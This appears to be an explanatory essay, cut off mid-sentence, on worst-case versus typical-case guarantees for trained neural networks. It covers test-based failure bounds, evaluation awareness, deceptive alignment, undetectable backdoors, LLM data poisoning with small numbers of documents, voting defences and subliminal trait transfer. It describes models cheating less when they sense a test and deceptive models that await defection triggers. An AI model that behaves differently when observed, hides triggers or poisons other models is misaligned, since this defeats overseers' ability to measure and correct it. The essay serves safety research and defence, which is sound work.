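# Worst-case and typical-case theories of trained neural networks, and the cryptographic limits on certifying them

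## What would it mean to guarantee how a trained network behaves?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, scores its errors with a loss (a number that is large when the output is bad), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The trained network is a mathematical function f that turns an input x, such as a photograph or a user's request, into an output f(x). Anyone who has the weights can compute f(x) for any given x, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the behavior of f on untried inputs has to be established by reasoning rather than testing.

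A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, dataset or model an adversary could choose within stated limits. A typical-case theory makes statements that hold on average, or with high probability, over random inputs, data or weights. The two are easy to confuse because both may concern the same network and the same failure.

### Three kinds of claim

Besides f, a guarantee needs a distribution D of inputs (how often each input turns up) and a property that the outputs should have. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, uses an AI engineering assistant as its example. The input is a project description, the output is a suggested action, and a detector C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. One can then claim any of the following:

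- Average loss: the mean of loss(x, f(x)), for x drawn from D, is at most ε.
- Failure probability: Pr[C(f(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D, is at most δ.
- Every input: C(f(x)) = 0 for all x in a set S.

Training directly reduces the average loss, and a low average limits the failure rate. If no loss is negative and every failure has a loss of at least 1, then an average loss of ε means that at most a fraction ε of inputs are failures. This bound is coarse, since an average loss of 0.01 still allows one failure in a hundred inputs. A language model's average loss also never gets close to zero, because text is partly unpredictable.

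Suppose the inputs are strings of 40 bits, all equally likely. There are about 1.1 trillion of them, so a failure probability of one in a billion allows about 1,100 bad inputs, while a statement about every input allows none. That statement also doesn't depend on D, so it still holds if some inputs become more or less frequent, provided they all stay inside S. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) start from the same distinction in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, noting that average accuracy gives no guarantee for any fixed input, including the one a user has.

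For a single trained network, the probability is taken over inputs. Many typical-case theories also average over networks with randomly chosen weights. If one network in a thousand fails on every input and the others never fail, the failure rate over random networks and random inputs is 0.1%, but each network's own failure rate is either 0% or 100%.

The Alignment Research Center uses logical formulas to show the danger of treating a trained network as a random one. In a 3-CNF formula, each clause joins up to three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or", and an assignment of values satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. A random assignment makes a three-variable clause true with probability 7/8, so for random formulas with three such clauses, the average share of satisfying assignments is (7/8)³, or about 0.67. In the Center's example, a formula with three clauses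 over five variables has 20 satisfying assignments out of 32, or 0.625, which is close to that average. But the average can be far off for a formula chosen on purpose. With 100 clauses, the random average is under two in a million, yet a formula that repeats one clause 100 times still has a share of 7/8. Training is also a deliberate selection, so treating a trained network as a random one would, in the Center's words, "produce a terrible estimate" of its chance of catastrophe.

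### What a clean test record supports

The usual evidence about a trained network is a test. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D and the network fails on none of them. If the true failure probability is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that makes this smaller than 0.05. The largest p that remains satisfies n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, so for small p it is approximately 3/n. The absence of a side effect from a drug trial does not show that the drug never causes it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on the same "rule of 3" in this situation.

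A million clean tests therefore give an upper bound of three failures in a million uses, which still allows up to 3,000 expected failures over a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests. Real test sets are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model receives billions a day. A thousand clean tests allow up to three million expected failures over a billion uses.

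You can learn more from each test by assuming more. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimated how often the model would give a harmful answer if asked repeatedly, then extrapolated from the ten highest rates to the highest rate in a much larger set of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is useful for deciding what to fix before release, but it assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond the tested range. The 3/n bound does not require that assumption.

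A clean record can support even less than 3/n suggests when harm takes several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task, with ten failed attempts on record at each milestone. At 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of completing the task in deployment stays within 1% for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure.

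All of these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the audit does not test it. If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing, the simple 3/n bound becomes 3k/n. The test results alone cannot be used to determine k, and there is no bound if deployment includes inputs that had no chance of appearing in the tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that infers the current year from its input, behaves normally if the year is before 2032, and behaves differently from then on. A tester in 2026 could run a trillion ordinary queries without seeing a failure. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not expose the behavior either, since a capable model could notice that the rest of the text does not fit.

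A model that can recognize tests breaks the bound in the same way, and can do so before 2032. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest in that family.

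The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognize a test act on that knowledge. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would fear. Telling a model that it was in a test changed little, but telling it what the test was for changed a lot. A quick experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, points the other way for a newer model. In a task built to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut, adding one line about a benchmark of agent behavior cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly moved (57% to 53%). cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*,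 cites Anthropic's finding for the related model Mythos 5.2 that in 43% of audit transcripts, reviewers who looked at the model's internal states judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic did not estimate how the choices changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. The direction of the effect hardly matters for the 3/n bound, because once behavior depends on whether the input looks like a test, the tests sample a different distribution from the one of interest.

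### Why ask for the worst case?

Alignment researchers are particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act otherwise later. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and describes a trained system that has its own goals and knows enough about the training objective to seem to fit it better than it does. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a model with a robustly aligned one. The two behave almost identically on typical training inputs, so an average over training inputs cannot distinguish them. They differ on what the Center calls defection triggers, which are inputs with clues that training is over.

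The Center points out in a footnote on tail risk that the model could misbehave at random, without recognizing its situation, at a rate too low to show up in training but high enough to matter later. If it misbehaved once in ten billion uses on average, a billion training episodes would probably contain no incident, while a hundred billion later uses would contain about ten.

How much this matters depends on how much harm one incident can do. In a post on *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Center, worked out when good average behavior is enough. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before developers can retrain the model on the results, and T the total number of decisions. Under favorable conditions, the total loss compared with an aligned model grows no faster than ρk√T. The loss per decision then shrinks as T grows,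 and retraining on each new batch of inputs handles shifts as they occur. The bound is a theorem only when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), and Christiano argues for it informally for neural networks. If one decision can do irreversible damage on a large scale, the bound is useless, because ρ is as large as everything at stake and retraining would come too late.

People argue for worst-case statements for different reasons, and the reasons do not all support the same demand. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, distinguishes between them. If something is optimizing against you, assuming the worst is simply predicting what it will do. Ten people who check the proposals of a hostile and more capable AI will miss the harmful one it picks, even if harmful proposals are rare among all possible proposals. The algorithm that adjusts the weights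 during training, however, is not working against the developer. It might produce a deceptive model because deceptive models are common among those it can reach, and then "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist". If half the reachable models were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

Other reasons on Shlegeris's list concern where to put effort, and they don't require believing that the worst case will occur. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, mostly because a scheme that survives this will also survive anything milder. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely may still work on the bad scenarios because extra work makes the most difference there. Small risks also add up. If there are a hundred independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one happens.

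The objection to worst-case guarantees is that they may be impossible to achieve. If an adversary can choose the correct answers on every input a learner has not seen, no learning algorithm does better than guessing on those inputs. A system that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but in machine learning there may be no such system, and a standard that every system fails doesn't help anyone choose what to deploy. Even a system that passes may have given up much of its usefulness. The solution is to limit the adversary, and the value of the guarantee then depends on which inputs, changes to the training data, and models the limits allow. For deceptive alignment, Shlegeris's distinction suggests different limits for different stages. During training, the question is how often a deceptive model results. Once such a model exists, it can choose when to act, so a defense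 that blocks only some of its options achieves little.

### Certifiers, and what computation allows

A certifier is an algorithm that examines a model and decides whether to accept it as having a stated property. It is sound if it never accepts a model that lacks the property, and complete if it accepts every model that has it. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by rejecting every model, as is completeness alone by accepting every model.

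The toy network f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 0 on inputs between 0 and 1. A certifier might try to prove that the output stays between −0.5 and 0.5 by bounding the two terms separately. It would find that each term lies between 0 and 1, conclude only that their difference lies between −1 and 1, and reject the network even though it has the property. This certifier is sound but incomplete. For inputs of finite length, testing every input would be both sound and complete, but 40-bit inputs already require about a trillion runs, and a photograph has millions of bits.

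Computer scientists classify algorithms by how their running time grows with the input length n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, and "efficient" usually means polynomial time. At n = 100, the polynomial n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. One is 3-SAT, which asks whether any assignment satisfies a given 3-CNF formula. Checking one assignment is fast, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard. If a network misbehaves exactly when its input satisfies some 3-CNF formula F, then deciding whether it has any bad input is 3-SAT.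 Deciding whether its failure probability over uniformly random inputs is zero is also 3-SAT, so both questions are NP-hard. But NP-hardness is itself a worst-case notion, since it concerns the hardest formulas, and many formulas are easy to solve.

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on random instances. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, any polynomial-time algorithm has at most a negligible probability of finding a matching input, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other such power as the input length n grows. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since recovering them from the product appears to be hard. Hilton's example is a hash function, which scrambles its input into a short string of bits. A network could misbehave only on inputs whose hash begins with 80 zeros. Random testing would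 need about 10²⁴ tries to find one, and with a good hash function nobody knows a much faster search.

The last two terms describe how alike two distributions are. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell them apart with more than negligible advantage over guessing. For example, if a good cipher stretches a random 128-bit key into a million bits, the result passes every efficient test for randomness. An algorithm with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys to see whether one produces the string.

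Two distributions are statistically close if no algorithm, however slow, can tell them apart with more than a stated small advantage. One flip of a fair coin and one flip of a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time are close in this sense, with an advantage of at most 0.001. A million flips of each are not close, because counting heads identifies the coin about 84% of the time. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism, planted in a model, that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output. An inspector with enough computing time may be able to detect the tampering if tampered models are only computationally indistinguishable from untampered ones, but more time will not help if the two are statistically close.

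## Who is the adversary: the inputs, the training data or the model itself?

Someone who wants a network to misbehave may be able to choose its inputs, corrupt its training data, fix the random numbers used in training, or write the weights. Security researchers describe each kind of access as a game that specifies the order of moves and what each player controls and knows. A worst-case guarantee has to hold against every strategy the rules allow. The order of moves matters because whoever moves later can respond to earlier moves. Formulas express this order through the order of "for every" and "there exists", which can change the strength of a claim. For example, saying that every lock has a key that opens it is much weaker than saying that one key opens every lock.

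### Four games

An adversary who controls only the inputs acts after the developer has honestly trained a network f. An ordinary input x with correct answer y is drawn at random, and the adversary, who may know all the weights, replaces x with some x′ from a permitted set B(x), such as all photographs that differ only slightly from x. If f gets x′ wrong, x′ is called an adversarial example.

Data poisoning, the corruption of training data, happens before the network exists, so a guarantee against it must concern the training algorithm A rather than a particular network. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) models the attack as a game. A clean training set S and a test example (x, y) are drawn at random from the same distribution D. The adversary sees both and replaces up to a fraction η of S, producing S′. The developer sees only S′,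 trains on it, and wins if the resulting network A(S′) labels x correctly. The adversary could be, for example, a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get one application approved.

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who chooses the training algorithm and supplies the data, and a service provider who uses both faithfully but picks the random numbers dishonestly. The attack succeeds if the network passes every efficient test and the provider can still change the network's output on any input.

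An adversary who chooses the weights directly has the most freedom. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this adversary with two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor replaces honest training and returns a network and a secret key. Activate uses the key to change any input x into a nearby x′ on which the network gives a different answer. The change from x to x′ is called the trigger. The client, who sees the network but not the key, tries to distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

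In each game, the defender would like a different statement to be true:

- Inputs: it is unlikely, over (x, y), that there exists an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y.
- Training data: for every D, it is unlikely, over S and (x, y), that there exists a permitted S′ with A(S′)(x) ≠ y.
- Random numbers: there exists an efficient test that, for every dishonest way of picking the random numbers, tells the resulting networks from honest ones.
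- Weights: there exists an efficient test that, for every Backdoor algorithm, tells its networks from honest ones.

For inputs and training data, "there exists" is inside the probability, so the adversary can choose a different attack for each x. An adversary who wants to lower the network's overall accuracy must choose one poisoned training set S′ before x is drawn. Suppose that for each of 1,000 equally likely inputs, some poisoned training set makes the network wrong on that input alone. An adversary who knows the input in advance can always cause an error, but the probability of success falls to 1/1,000 if the adversary must choose S′ first.

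For random numbers and weights, the client needs one test that works against every attack. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a single algorithm, Backdoor, can produce networks that escape detection by every efficient test that only queries them. For some simple kinds of network, there is also such an algorithm that defeats efficient tests of the weights. This is worse for the client than if each test missed some backdoor, since attackers and inspectors could then take turns improving. The result holds even if the client knows the algorithm. A test with the key built in would work, but Backdoor draws the key at random after the client has settled on a test. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of recognizing a trigger when it arrives. The trigger is chosen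 at random, because an adversary free to choose it would win too easily.

### Outvoting the poison

A developer can defend against poisoned data without identifying the poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into disjoint parts, train one model on each part, and answer every query by majority vote. A fixed function assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so adding or removing one example never moves the others. They also make training deterministic, so that the same part always yields the same model. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one model's vote.

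Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, 180 for "stop sign" and 70 for "speed limit". Each vote the adversary switches from "stop sign" to "speed limit" narrows the lead of 110 by two, so 55 switched votes produce a tie. The answer therefore tolerates 55 added or removed examples if ties go to "stop sign", and 54 if they do not. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, perhaps in a different part, so the vote tolerates only 27 altered examples.

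This is a worst-case guarantee for one input. The vote on this photograph is the same for every training set within 55 additions or removals of the one used. The guarantee applies even if the training set is already poisoned. If an adversary has added 40 examples, the clean set is 40 removals away, so the vote is the same as it would have been with clean data. That answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only stability. Hanneke and colleagues note that a learner that ignores its data and always gives the same label is perfectly stable.

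The drawback is that each model learns from a small share of the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set with 50,000 small training photographs, they could certify at least half against only nine such changes.

Hanneke and colleagues worked out how well any defense can do against targeted poisoning. If some rule in a class labels all the clean data correctly, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that label a number 1 if it lies in some interval and 0 otherwise have d = 2. They can label any two numbers in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three numbers and leaves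 out the middle one.

Hanneke and colleagues prove the upper bound by splitting the data into 7ηn parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. Suppose the class is the intervals and the adversary may replace 1,000 of a million training examples (η = 0.1%). There are then 7,000 parts of about 143 examples each. A classical learning algorithm trained on m clean examples errs on at most about d/m of inputs, which is 2/143 or 1.4% here. The adversary can corrupt at most a seventh of the models, so the vote can go wrong only if at least 5/14 of the models (36%) would have been wrong without the poisoning. Since at most about 1.4% are wrong on average, this happens on at most about 4% of inputs. Larger parts would give better models but fewer of them, so the adversary could corrupt a larger share.

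The lower bound shows that, for almost any class, there is a distribution on which every learner errs at a rate proportional to dη, up to a cap of 1%, and more data doesn't help if the poisoned fraction stays the same. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, voting among models that use the most data-efficient learner available is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that, if the individual models already resist false labels, splitting the training data into a few parts can give stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many.

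When no rule fits the data perfectly, a deterministic learner can fail almost completely. Suppose a learner trains on 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and then guesses one more toss, which the adversary has already seen. Without poisoning, any guess is right half the time. If the adversary can alter 1% of the training data, or 100 of the tosses, it can nearly always push the majority to the wrong side, because the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. A learner that guesses the majority is then wrong about 98% of the time.

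A learner can avoid this by guessing at random, with odds that shift gradually as the share of heads rises, so that a small change in that share changes the odds only slightly. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that, with such randomization, the lowest achievable error is about √(dη) above that of the best rule in the class, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and 1% of the data poisoned, the excess is on the order of ten percentage points. Seeing the learner's random numbers before choosing the poison doesn't help the adversary against a suitably designed learner, because the distribution D was fixed before the learner drew them.

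### How much poison does a language model need?

The theorems measure poison as a fraction of the data, but for language models trained in the usual way, the absolute number of poisoned documents seems to matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish into the training text. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The pattern held when they gave an existing model a short round of further training, where raising the number of clean examples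 from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack succeeded.

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors can survive later training on clean data and work more often in larger models, up to 4 billion weights. In contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the effect of poison that makes a model favor one name over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%.

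A fixed number of poisoned documents is a shrinking fraction of a growing dataset, so for a fixed class of functions dη shrinks too. This is consistent with the experiments, because the theorem is about the best possible learner, and ordinary training is not optimal. The theorem also counts errors on inputs drawn from D, where the trigger almost never occurs. At this scale its upper bound on the error rate is useless anyway, because it exceeds 1. The VC dimension of a large network is typically at least comparable to its number of weights, so with 13 billion weights and 0.00016% of the data poisoned, dη is around 20,000.

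Voting would still give a guarantee against 250 inserted documents, but the winning answer would have to lead by about 500 votes, so the developer would need at least 500 models even if they all agreed. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words), so dividing these among 500 models would leave each with about half a billion. The guarantee also rests on the pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned document gives the adversary full control of a model, whereas 100 documents were not enough in these experiments.

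*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to text for the smaller datasets used in later training. The older method does not carry over directly, because a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged, and poison may change any of them. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify several tokens together. They also distinguish stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the adversary cannot cause a particular harmful output. Validity is often what matters, since many harmless sentences could replace one another. For an AI agent's calls to software tools, they certified validity with up to 0.5% of the dataset modified. In practical backdoor attacks, splitting and voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. However, every model has to run for every answer, and they leave the resulting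 delay as an open problem.

### Guarantees do not carry over between adversaries

In the 180-to-70 vote, someone who puts a sticker on the stop sign might turn all 250 votes without touching the training data. The developer could still certify the vote on the altered photograph, but this would only show that poison did not cause the wrong answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against backdoors on the assumption that the attacker cannot succeed by altering the test input alone. The certificate also depends on the developer having split the data and trained the models. A supplier who delivers 250 models, supposedly trained on separate parts of the data, could have written the weights of all of them.

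Robustness to altered inputs can also fail to carry over from an honestly trained network to a backdoored one. Suppose a training algorithm, run honestly, always produces a network with no adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if an undetectable backdoor exists for that algorithm, a dishonest provider can deliver a network that has an adversarial example near every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. Proving that the provider ran the right code on the right data would not rule this out if the provider also picked the random numbers. Only a certificate computed from the delivered weights avoids the problem. A proof that no x′ in B(x) changes the answer holds however the weights were produced, though it covers only the inputs and changes it specifies.

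The limits on the adversary that make a defense possible differ from game to game. Voting assumes a limit on how many training examples the adversary changes, but allows those examples to change the network's behavior on any share of inputs. In the game that Christiano and colleagues define, the adversary may rewrite the network completely, as long as the new network almost always agrees with the original. Neither limit implies the other, so assuming an adversary who writes the weights is not always the safest choice, even though that adversary could copy any network that poisoned data would produce.

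### Trusting the data but not the model

Any plan to guarantee a network's behavior has to decide what to treat as hostile. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who does not speak for the whole organization, treats the model as potentially hostile but not the source of its data. He wants to estimate a model's failure rate from its weights. This also requires a distribution of inputs, which has to be measured by sampling because nobody can work out from the weights how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. Winer thinks sampling is safe here because nothing has optimized nature to look good to us, whereas training has optimized the weights to do so, "and quite possibly to fool us". In a footnote, he makes an exception for "fears of data poisoning".

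The argument is good for the kind of data in this example. Students who want help with homework are not trying to bias anyone's estimate, and a larger sample gives a more accurate picture of what they ask. Poisoned training data does not directly refute the argument either, because it acts through the weights, and Winer already proposes to treat the weights as hostile, whatever shaped them.

The footnote still matters because someone may deliberately choose an input after the estimate is made. A network with a backdoor like those of Souly and colleagues fails only when the trigger is present, and ordinary users never type it. A perfect estimator that averaged over inputs sampled from D would correctly find a failure probability near zero, but the person who planted the backdoor can still cause the failure by typing the trigger. The risk from that person depends on whether an input that causes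 the failure exists and who knows it, which the average over D does not measure.

Text written by models is a problem for a different reason: it comes from weights that training has optimized. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, note that it enters training data when developers generate synthetic text, refine models on their own outputs, or collect web pages that models wrote. They trained a language model to prefer owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded every output that contained a word. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. When asked to choose an animal, the copy mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers. They repeated the step with each new copy as the teacher, and the tenth generation still mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers. The original model mentioned them in none of 300. These figures come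 from three chains, two of which they picked because more of the teacher's output passed the filter, so they may not be typical.

Every model in those chains began as a copy of the same model, and earlier work suggested that such transfer might need a shared starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that transfer also happens without one, but is much weaker. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from two different model families, 14% did, by a median of 2.5 points. In one of the families, much of the effect remained when Tang and colleagues kept only the frequency of each number and randomized everything else, so someone checking the examples one at a time would find nothing unusual.

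Both experiments show that a model's traits can reach another model through data that looks unrelated to them, but neither shows a model using this route deliberately, and a liking for owls is not a plan to deceive. Voting would not stop this, because if one model wrote much of the training text, its traits could turn up in all 250 parts, and a tolerance of 55 examples would not help. The same concern applies to the inputs that Winer wants to sample. AI agents increasingly read files and messages written by other copies of the same model, and a deceptive model could send its copies inputs on which they misbehave. Winer's distinction is sound for data from people with no interest in the result. An estimate that also has to hold against hostile users must cover every input they could send, and text written by a model deserves as much suspicion as the model's weights.

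## What do theories of typical behavior predict, and where do they stop?

The perceptron, a network with a single neuron, is simple enough that theorists have calculated both its typical and its worst-case performance. It multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin, and the output depends on which side the input lies.

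To study learning, theorists use one perceptron, the teacher, to label P random inputs. A learning algorithm uses these examples to choose the weights of a second perceptron, the student. The student's error is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher on a new random input. If the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the error equals θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. For example, an angle of 1.8 degrees means an error of 1%.

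### The same learning curve, calculated twice

In the typical case, the error depends on the number of examples per weight, α = P/N. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) gives the errors for large α. A student picked at random from all those that fit the training data has an error of about 0.625/α. Choosing the student whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training example lowers this to 0.5005/α. The best possible method, a majority vote among all the students that fit, lowers it to 0.442/α.

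A rough count explains the 1/α. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the number of students with a given error ε that still fit the data after P examples. Among all possible students, the share with an error near ε grows roughly as εᴺ when ε is small, so bad students vastly outnumber good ones. But a student with error ε fits P random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᴾ, or about e^(−εP). The product is largest at ε = N/P = 1/α, and nearly all the students that still fit the data have about that error.

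This count gives a constant of 1 instead of 0.625 because it averages the number of remaining students over all training sets, and a few unusual training sets that leave enormous numbers of students dominate the average. To describe an ordinary training set, physicists instead average the logarithm, using the replica method. The method long lacked a rigorous justification, but *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) notes that mathematicians have since proved its results for the best possible learner and for learners that minimize a convex loss.

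These formulas assume that the inputs are independent and random with uncorrelated components, that the teacher is also a perceptron and makes no mistakes, and that N and P go to infinity at a fixed ratio. In that limit, almost every training set leads to the same error, so the average also predicts the result of a single run. Buhot and colleagues simulated finite perceptrons and found that the error approached the theoretical value as N grew.

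The worst-case calculation starts from the VC dimension, which is N for perceptrons. They can produce every labeling of N linearly independent inputs, but any N + 1 inputs are linearly dependent, which rules out at least one labeling. Perceptrons can therefore label 2P inputs in at most about (2eα)ᴺ ways, far fewer than the 2²ᴾ possible. A standard bound then implies that, with high probability, every student that fits the data has an error of at most (2/α) × log₂(2eα), plus a term that vanishes as N grows.

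With 1,000 weights and 100,000 examples, α is 100 and the results are:

| Learner | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Random student that fits the data | Random directions | about 0.63% |
| Student with the widest margin | Random directions | about 0.50% |
| Majority vote of all students that fit | Random directions | about 0.44% |
| A learner designed for the worst case | Any distribution | at most about 1% |
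| Any student that fits the data | Any distribution | at most about 18% |

The 1% is the d/m guarantee from the analysis of poisoned data, with d = 1,000 and m = 100,000.

*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) traces the pessimism of VC bounds to three assumptions: the hardest teacher, the hardest distribution of inputs, and the worst student that fits the data. For the perceptron, allowing any teacher and any distribution weakens the guarantee only a little if the developer can choose the learner. Covering every student that fits the data weakens it much more, although slack in the proof accounts for some of the 18%.

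Even the VC bound is worst-case only in a limited sense. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes it as covering the distribution that a malicious adversary would choose. But the adversary must then draw both the training examples and the test inputs honestly from that distribution, and cannot pick a test input after seeing the student.

### When the two calculations disagree

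*On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* observes that typical and worst-case behavior are fairly similar for the ordinary perceptron but can differ greatly if every weight must be +1 or −1. A student perceptron with N such weights has only 2ᴺ possible settings. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) describes how the error of such a student, trained on examples labeled by a teacher of the same kind, drops suddenly to zero at a critical ratio α of examples to weights, whereas an ordinary perceptron improves smoothly. Counting the students at each level of error shows that this critical ratio is at most about 1.45. Above that bound, with high probability, only the teacher itself fits all the randomly drawn examples.

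A bound that uses only the number of students holds for any distribution, but it still allows an error of (ln 2)/α, or 46% at α = 1.5. An adversary might not be able to cause that much error, but could cause some. The VC dimension of this class is probably more than N/2. If so, an adversary could find N/2 inputs that the students can label in every possible way, and draw all examples from them. After 1.5N draws, about 5% of these inputs would not have appeared, and for some teacher any learner would do no better than guessing on them. The error would then be about 2.5% instead of zero.

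VC bounds on error usually exceed 100% for networks with more weights than training examples. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, cites experiments in which such networks did well on handwritten digits. The paper derives bounds that can be much tighter, but they require knowledge of the input distribution.

### Wide networks and singular learning theory

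Wide-network theory is one of two newer theories that try to describe what training finds in larger networks. It averages over the random weights from which training starts. Each neuron adds up many randomly weighted signals, so as the layers get wider, the network's outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution that depends only on the architecture. In one version of the limit, the weights move so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model. The network's error splits into components, and the component with strength λ shrinks as e^(−λt) over training time t. By the time a component with λ = 1 has fallen to 37% of its initial size, one with λ = 10 has fallen to 0.005%.

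The theory therefore predicts that networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 result by Canatar and colleagues that such patterns are learned faster and generalize better in infinitely wide networks. It also cites experiments in which small language models learned which words tend to follow which before they learned longer phrases and nested parentheses. This fits the predicted order, but the formula for the speed may not apply, because a network that learns new internal features is no longer a linear model.

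Singular learning theory, developed mainly by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, averages over weights after the data have arrived. It gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its initial probability times e^(−nℓ), where ℓ is its average loss on n training examples. The probability of a whole region of settings then depends on how low the loss gets there and on how much of the region has nearly that loss. For a region around a solution u, the negative logarithm of its probability is approximately

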